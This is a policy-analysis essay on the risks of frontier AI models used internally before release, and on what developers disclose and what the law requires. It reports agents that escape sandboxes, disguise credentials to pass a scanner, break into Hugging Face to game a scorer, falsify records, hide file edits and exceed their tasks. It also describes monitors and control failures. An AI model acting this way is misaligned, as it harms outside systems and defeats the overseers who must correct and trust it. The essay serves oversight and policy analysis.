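Early in training, Mythos Preview showed signs of unusually strong abilities. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

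Internal use still revealed faults. The system card describes some problematic actions by early versions and problems in Anthropic's own safety processes. A short review can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something reckless in a fraction *r* of its tasks, the chance that a review of *n* tasks catches at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a serious problem that occurs in one in 10,000 tasks, and the review covers 2,000 tasks. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is about 18%. If staff then give the model 100,000 tasks, they can expect about ten cases. A review that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that the model is free of rare, serious behaviour.

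OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 it announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when staff used the model. In one test, they told it to post its results only in the company's Slack chat, but the test's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it.

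OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no harm because it timed out.

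OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

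In October 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the proofs but can't learn much from them about how the model behaves when it has access to a company's computers.

### What could go wrong

The main arguments about internal models came before most of these cases. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected to safety policies that focused on testing models just before public release. A powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or unwanted goals of its own. Testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Three months later, Stix and colleagues examined how an internal model could escape control or give its developer too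 much power.

OpenAI has since accepted METR's basic point. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others.

#### Theft of the weights

An intruder or a dishonest employee who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. METR therefore considers training a model harder to undo than using it. A company can quickly stop using a model, but it has to protect the weights for as long as it keeps them.

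The July incident gives only indirect evidence about this risk. OpenAI's agents started in a closed test environment and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters (groups of linked computers). Skilled human intruders might gain the same access, and they would be looking for the model weights.

Keeping a model internal may reduce the number of copies, but OpenAI's response also shows that a developer can still lose track of them. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything running on the family of models responsible and locking away the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved version still running.

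#### Harm to outside systems

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. If the model gets out of the test environment, it can use those skills on real systems. The owners of those systems never agreed to take part and may not know the model exists.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, with tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe two months of warning signs.

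| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
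| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI says its own customers were not affected.

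METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal-only model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the test.

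The agents were mainly trying to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks had no possible solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many agents already had the answer they needed, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

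METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI, which had trained the internal model to collaborate, concluded that its agents did not distrust instructions from other agents consistently enough.

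Stix and colleagues were most worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues long-term goals of its own. The agents in July were instead trying to pass a test, but they still did serious damage. Some of them also worked on ways to hide their actions. METR found that about 7% of the agents' records contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries it found were small experiments, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer, not people. But the same technique could mislead people who rely on those records to supervise a model.

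METR's count of agents is more reliable than its description of their motives. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine. They gave much of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, and found errors in its analysis. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version.

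The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. This finding is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

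A review before internal deployment can also come too late. Agents were already exchanging notes and reaching the internet while OpenAI was training its models. METR had warned in its essay that such problems could arise in training, and this prediction has probably held up best.

Anthropic had similar problems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's setup mistakes contributed to these breaches, whereas OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get through barriers that OpenAI had tested.

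Impossible tasks are a recurring cause of such incidents. The first agent to probe OpenAI's shared service in May had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which summarises a Live Science article, reports that some tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests were also difficult or impossible. OpenAI now trains models by rewarding them for identifying a broken task and stopping. This addresses a clear cause of the July attack, but a model that stops too readily would be less useful for difficult research.

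#### Influence on later models

Developers use existing models to write training code, produce training examples and check the work of new models. A model with an unwanted goal could favour that goal in any of these jobs. The next model might then acquire the goal and help to train its own successor. Staff could miss the problem if they relied on the same family of models to look for it. Stix and colleagues considered this a main route to losing control.

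None of the 2026 cases shows a model deliberately shaping its successor, but some show how bad behaviour can spread. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI later stopped training and using models derived from the one that had led the attack. METR did not investigate whether that model could have influenced public models, for instance by producing training data for them.

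METR's own work shows how hard it is to use one model to check another. One of the agents in the attack had proposed a malicious change to a private code repository and given it a harmless-looking description. The model that METR used to review the records did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked the model for a second review, which suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. METR found no evidence that the model was lying, and poor judgement would explain the result, but a developer that relied on such reviews could still miss a dangerous tendency.

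The risk also depends on how much research the models do. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for automated research, the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra seven months later suggests models are taking on more of this work.

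METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside assessment of models inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

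The July attack came four months after the assessment ended. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on something no one had asked for, and the people responsible for security did not understand what was happening. OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it understood. The attack was not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. These events fit METR's conclusion in the spring, although the attack was larger than "small" suggests.

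#### Power gathered unseen

An internal model could also make its developer too powerful. If a company used a model to speed up its research and kept the results secret, its lead could grow, and a few executives could come to control abilities that governments and the public did not know about. They could use those abilities for commercial or political advantage before anyone could respond. Stix and colleagues warned that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. METR was also concerned that individual employees might misuse a model for ideological reasons.

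There is much less evidence for this risk. The 2026 incidents were failures of control, and none involved an executive or employee seeking power. Developers also had strong reasons to publicise what their models could do, since they were competing for customers and investors. With the mathematics manuscripts, for example, a company advertised an ability before selling it.

There is better evidence that outsiders learn about problems late. According to UA.News, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into an Australian government statistics service on 18 June and then three more government systems. Australian officials complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them. It is unclear from this account whether the agent ran on a released model, but the delay shows how much a government can depend on a developer's willingness to report.

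METR's assessment of the four companies had the same weakness. The companies could not veto its publication, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also says it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. These limits make it hard to rule out a hidden concentration of power, but they do not make one likely. The argument still rests mainly on companies' incentives.

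### The case for using models internally first

A developer has to run a model to learn how it behaves, and running it inside the company is usually safest. Staff are few and identifiable, and the company can record everything the model does for them and withdraw it without disrupting customers. OpenAI makes this argument about its long-horizon model, which failed in ways the company's existing tests had not predicted. If customers had used it first, they would have encountered the same faults with less supervision.

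The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports this argument, because internal tests found the problems and the model was never released to the public. METR and Stix et al. do not oppose internal use either. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to monitor models more closely afterwards. Stix et al. wanted rules on which staff could use a model, and a board to oversee those decisions.

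The July incident shows that these advantages depend on the developer using its controls. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents by reading their written reasoning, but it had not applied this monitoring to the tests where the attack began. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

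OpenAI also found that the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Customers had protections that the company's own tests lacked. A test of full ability has to omit some of them, but a monitor that only watches for an escape does not affect the score, so there was little reason to leave it off.

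OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. Even with these measures, it paused training of its most capable models in September. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

Internal use is also easier to stop than public use, but only if someone decides to stop it. OpenAI began shutting down the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first note between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level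 access across several clusters, so a 30-minute response to an early alert could have prevented much of the damage. The rule would have mattered even more on 27 June, when staff saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

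## What developers publish about restricted models

Most of what outsiders know about restricted models comes from documents that the developers write. In 2026 these ranged from a system card of more than 240 pages to an announcement with a few test results. They follow no common format, so readers have to work out which version of a model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what the developer left out.

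### From full cards to launch announcements

| Form | Example from 2026 | Reason given for publishing | Version tested | Left out | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full card for a withheld model | Claude Mythos Preview, April | To learn about the model while preparing public ones | Final version with safeguards, unless stated otherwise | Outdated tests; some research details | Yes, including METR and Epoch AI |
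| Joint card | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Company practice for each major release | Mythos for ability, Fable for what users get | A separate alignment assessment of Fable | Yes, including METR |
| Card on the differences | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June | To describe what differs from GPT-5.5 | The restricted model | Most results outside biology; tests of refusals | None described |
| Announcement, card promised | GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Further evaluations to follow | Labelled by model and access tier | The tests behind the risk rating | Early customers only |
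| No card confirmed | GPT-6 Cyber, November | None | The restricted model and GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic documented Mythos Preview much as it would a public model. The card covers user wellbeing and political bias, but in an appendix, because few people would use the model. Anthropic left out biological tests on which the older Opus 4.5 had already reached the ceiling, and another test whose tasks and scoring it had come to doubt. Readers lose little from this, because a test that every recent model passes can't distinguish the new one from the others.

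METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Mythos Preview before its release. Other partners tested its hacking skills. It was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. Anthropic does not name the partners who ran the hacking tests and reports the results in its own words, so readers cannot check the summary from the card alone.

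Anthropic (2026) says its joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 clearly marks throughout which of the two models was tested. But two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but in cybersecurity it matters a great deal which of the two was tested. Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 performed only about as well as its fallback model, Opus 4.8. Both results are correct, but only the Mythos 5 result measures what the shared weights can do.

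The joint card also discusses a danger that a card for Fable alone could have left out. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced groups cause harm. It adds that a highly capable state that tried hard could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. That warning also applies to the public product, which runs on the same weights.

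Anthropic used a joint card again for version 5.1 in September. The company says it publishes a card with each major release, so it can decide whether a smaller update needs one.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers the June version of its life-sciences model and confirms that OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further. The card gives few results outside biology because OpenAI considers the two models comparable in other areas and gave them the same safety training. It relies on the earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for the risk that AI might speed up its own development.

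This avoids repetition but assumes that the extra training changed little outside biology. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, some models trained to comply with harmful requests began to misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI used legitimate scientific material, which makes such side effects much less likely. But it also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so a few general behaviour tests would have been worth reporting.

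A more serious gap is that the card reports no test of how reliably GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, although OpenAI states that the model still refuses them. Reliability matters more for this model than for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI does not block GPT-Rosalind-5.5's dangerous answers in real time. The company relies on vetting customers beforehand and on monitoring that may detect misuse only after the model has answered.

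The card gives more detail about the model's abilities. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test about how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all the tests of dangerous biological knowledge and skill except one, which involved finding faults in virus experiments. Outside organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological security, helped to write some of the questions, but the card does not describe any outside safety test of the model.

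OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August without a card and promised one "at a later date". The announcement labels each completion rate with the model and access tier, so readers can tell which safeguards were on. It also rates the model's cybersecurity capability High but not Critical, without giving the results behind the rating. The only outsiders it quotes are customers who had early access and liked the model. It is unclear whether the promised card has appeared, or whether GPT-6 Cyber has one. A card for GPT-6 Cyber would matter more, since OpenAI rates that model Critical.

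The card for the GPT-5.6 family is a poor substitute for one specific to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the restricted model. In the family card, OpenAI defends broad access partly by saying that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That may not be true of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically to get better at developing chains of exploits.

### Which version a score belongs to

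A score in a system card may come from the helpful-only, restricted or public version of a model. To interpret it, readers need to know which weights the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the developer obtained the score. For example, they need these details to interpret the Mythos Preview card's finding that biologists who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors when they planned how to produce a virus.

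Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
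| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The 4.3 figure is for a helpful-only version that Anthropic made from an earlier snapshot, because a trial of this kind takes too long to run on the final one. Anthropic judged from automated tests that the two versions had comparable abilities in the areas that matter for this risk. That is reasonable, but Anthropic gave its partners a different version from the one in the trial.

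The trial also had no safeguards, whereas Project Glasswing partners used the model with some in place. Anthropic kept classifiers on Mythos Preview that blocked dangerous biology in real time, and granted exemptions only through access controls. In cybersecurity, it monitored the partners' requests without blocking them. The hacking scores in the card are therefore a fair guide to what a partner could do with the model, but the 4.3 reflects help that a partner without an exemption should not have been able to get.

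The comparison with Opus 4.6 is somewhat uncertain. The card labels only the Mythos versions as helpful-only. If the Opus 4.6 group had an ordinary version that sometimes refused, part of the gap would come from refusals rather than ability. The groups were also small, and the trials differed. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may help explain why Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6.

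Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. A simple model shows what that mark means. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, and a procedure had *f* of them on average, the chance of a procedure without any would be:

(1 − *f* ÷ 18)¹⁸

If procedures average 4.3 critical failures, the chance that one has none is about 0.7%. At an average of 1.8, it is about 15%. Most procedures would therefore still fail when results reached Anthropic's threshold, so the threshold serves as an early warning. In the trial itself, the best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic adds that even a perfect procedure would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory.

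For the automated biology tests in the same card, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. On one long virology task this was 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set for notable ability. Erring upwards is sensible when testing for danger, but the version released to partners may well have scored slightly lower, so 0.81 should not be read as its typical performance.

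A product name can also come to mean a different model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page says programmers can request the "latest" Red model by a general name, which by default gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber. If OpenAI points that name at a successor, a customer's software will start using the new model, and the results for GPT-5.6-Cyber will not apply to it.

### Risk reports

A system card describes one release. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the combined danger from all its models and the measures that limit it. If a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic has to explain publicly how the model changes the assessment. The policy also covers models that only staff use, if they may pose risks beyond those of the public ones.

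Mythos Preview was such a model. Anthropic judged that the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions was very low, but higher than for earlier models, and explained this in a separate update. Readers therefore need the card, the update and the latest Risk Report for the full picture. The reports also inform later cards. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites its August 2026 Risk Report, published with redactions, to explain why it had become less certain after the summer's disclosures about models misbehaving in cybersecurity tests.

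Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about how a new model affects the assessment, so a Risk Report is ultimately the company's assessment of itself. In one outside check, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Such checks are more valuable than a longer report because they can find problems the company does not know about.

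### What a report on internal use could cover

Developers publish system cards when they release a model, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose regular reports on internal use. The reports would cover any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems. They would include models that customers can also use, since a public model with access to the training code can do as much damage as a secret one.

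The paper sorts the information into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models are related to the public ones, where they are much stronger, how they score on a few public tests of research and coding, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
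- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and controls the models, how hard it has tried to defeat those controls, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, how staff can raise concerns, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

If a developer will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think are little burden to answer: which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures are in place, and how much of the training process humans review. They want the developer to publish a summary and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted evaluators.

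The paper recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Staff at Anthropic used Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the company announced it. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first note from one agent to another and the attack on Hugging Face. Either period could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports, so the provision for earlier reports is essential. The paper leaves the definition of a significant change to later work, but it discusses a proposal that developers update their reports whenever their earlier argument for safety no longer holds.

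#### The costs

Publishing the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a company's strategy and push competitors to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing only a rough measure, or giving the figure to regulators in private. Details of how a company uses its internal models could expose valuable working methods or attract bad publicity. Details of how it monitors them could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. Publishing general training methods carries less of this risk, because knowing the values a company tries to teach a model does not reveal a gap in its security.

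Publication can also weaken safety work indirectly. A company that must report whatever it finds may look less hard for problems, and a company with weak controls can excuse them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Confidential reviews would reduce the first problem but would not improve public accountability. The paper does not estimate how much staff time the reports would take. It predicts that most of the work will come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models, and that later reports will take less because they can reuse existing tests.

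The paper accepts that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That argument is less reassuring about honest omissions. The paper cites OpenAI's public description of how it monitors its coding agents as evidence that such disclosure is possible, but OpenAI had not applied that monitoring to the tests in which the July attack began. A truthful list of safety measures can therefore leave out an important gap, and it would be better to ask developers what proportion of internal activity each measure covers.

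### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card has one of the more detailed public accounts of internal use, spread across its chapters on the release decision, automated research and alignment. The last column of the table lists figures that the release decision and automated research chapters do not give.

| Category | What Anthropic reported | Figures not given |
|---|---|---|
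| Capabilities | A large advance on Opus 4.6; scores on research tasks | Share of internal computing |
| Usage | Extensive daily use, often with less supervision than earlier models had | Typical running time without human direction; share of training changes that humans review |
| Safety mitigations | A 24-hour review before wide use; later automated monitoring | Share of internal use that the monitoring covers |
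| Governance | Who makes the final risk judgement | Number of staff with access |

Some of these details may belong in the separate update, which covers Anthropic's safety measures at greater length. Of the four priority questions, the card best answers the one about how the model's abilities differ from those of public models. Its weakest answer is on human review of the training process, the only question that requires a number.

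#### How much the model sped up research

Anthropic asked 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions. The survey is too small to settle much, but Anthropic should have followed up with those five people.

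In another survey, technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent and the resulting speed-up are:

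ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

Mythos Preview would then have made research about 30% faster. Anthropic says only that the multiplier was below two. The 30% figure depends heavily on Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling would require, and the card does not show how Anthropic calculated that estimate.

Anthropic's second measure, which was harder to dismiss, combines many tests into one index of ability and compares how fast the index rose before and after a chosen date. With Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the date as before it, depending on the date chosen. If AI had caused this acceleration, Anthropic might have crossed its threshold for automated research. The company attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers, who said they had no significant help from AI.

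Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Readers of the published account see the worrying measurement and the company's conclusion, but must trust Anthropic about how it got from one to the other.

#### What went wrong

The account describes mistakes by early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, it edited files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations belonging to other staff,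 despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic found attempts to hide such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and no clear case in the final version. But it had already shared early versions with some outside pilot users, and it admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them. Outsiders reading a summary of the safeguards in place on 24 February would have learned about the 24-hour review but not about these problems.

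Charnock and colleagues write that information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often internal models cause trouble and how serious it is. Yet their example disclosures cover only how a company handles and reviews incidents, not which ones have happened, and none of their four priorities includes past incidents either. Anthropic's account is a good reason to add them, because its descriptions of the sandbox escape and the hidden edits show where the company's controls were weak much better than a list of safeguards does.

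## What the law requires to be reported

Two American state laws and the EU's AI Act require developers to report on their most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version became law on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

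| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | "Deploying" a new or substantially modified model | The same | "Placing on the market" |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The same, with a link to New York | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each deployed model | The same | Summary of training content |
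| For officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same | Notification; technical documents; incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Officials must keep the documents confidential |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

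The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, but California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation.

### Deployment in California

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The law places the most demanding duties on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

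Providing a model to a single customer counts as deployment, because the legal definition does not mention the public. Project Glasswing therefore seems to qualify, since Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. If the model exceeded the computing threshold, as seems likely, Anthropic had to publish some kind of report in April 2026. Its system card went far beyond the legal minimum.

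By the day it deploys a model, a developer must publish at least a transparency report that gives a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card. The law does not require them to test a helpful-only version of the model, or to label which version produced each result.

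"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Many harms discussed in system cards fall outside this definition.

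#### Variants of an existing model

Under SB 53, a restricted variant needs its own report if it is a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The law does not define this phrase, but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they apply it. This gives these developers considerable influence over when they must report. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law also does not define "material modification", the term used in its rule on revising the frameworks.

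GPT-5.6-Cyber would be difficult to exclude, because OpenAI retrained it to comply with hacking requests that the public model it is based on nearly always refuses. The law requires a report by the time of deployment, but the system card was due after launch. This does not prove a violation, because the law prescribes no format and the launch announcement might have served as the report. But the announcement gave OpenAI's risk rating without the results behind it, and it is debatable whether a rating alone summarises "the results of those assessments".

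Claude Mythos 5.2 is a less clear case because it has the same weights as the public Fable 5.2. If "model" means only the weights, Anthropic has not modified the model. But SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the classifiers around the weights. The answer makes little practical difference because a joint card covers both products.

SB 53 also makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer builds a restricted model for the government, a secrecy clause in the contract could therefore keep the model's report from the public.

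#### What California learns about internal use

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. A large developer must still explain in its public framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Readers can learn the company's general procedure from the framework, but not which models its staff are using.

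Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ...". The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public-records law.

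The word "any" could let a company avoid reporting by making no assessment, since it would then have nothing to summarise. The framework largely prevents this, because a large developer has to describe in it how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description. Skipping the assessment would normally violate the framework, but a vague framework would still leave the developer plenty of discretion.

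A bigger uncertainty is the meaning of "internal use", which SB 53 does not define. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that training and testing could count as development rather than use. On that reading, the quarterly summaries need not cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A broader reading fits the law's purpose better, because an agent that works for days with access to company systems poses much the same risk whether staff call its task a test or a job.

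When developers redact documents they publish, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule does not mention the confidential summaries, but a developer that writes its own summary can leave details out. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

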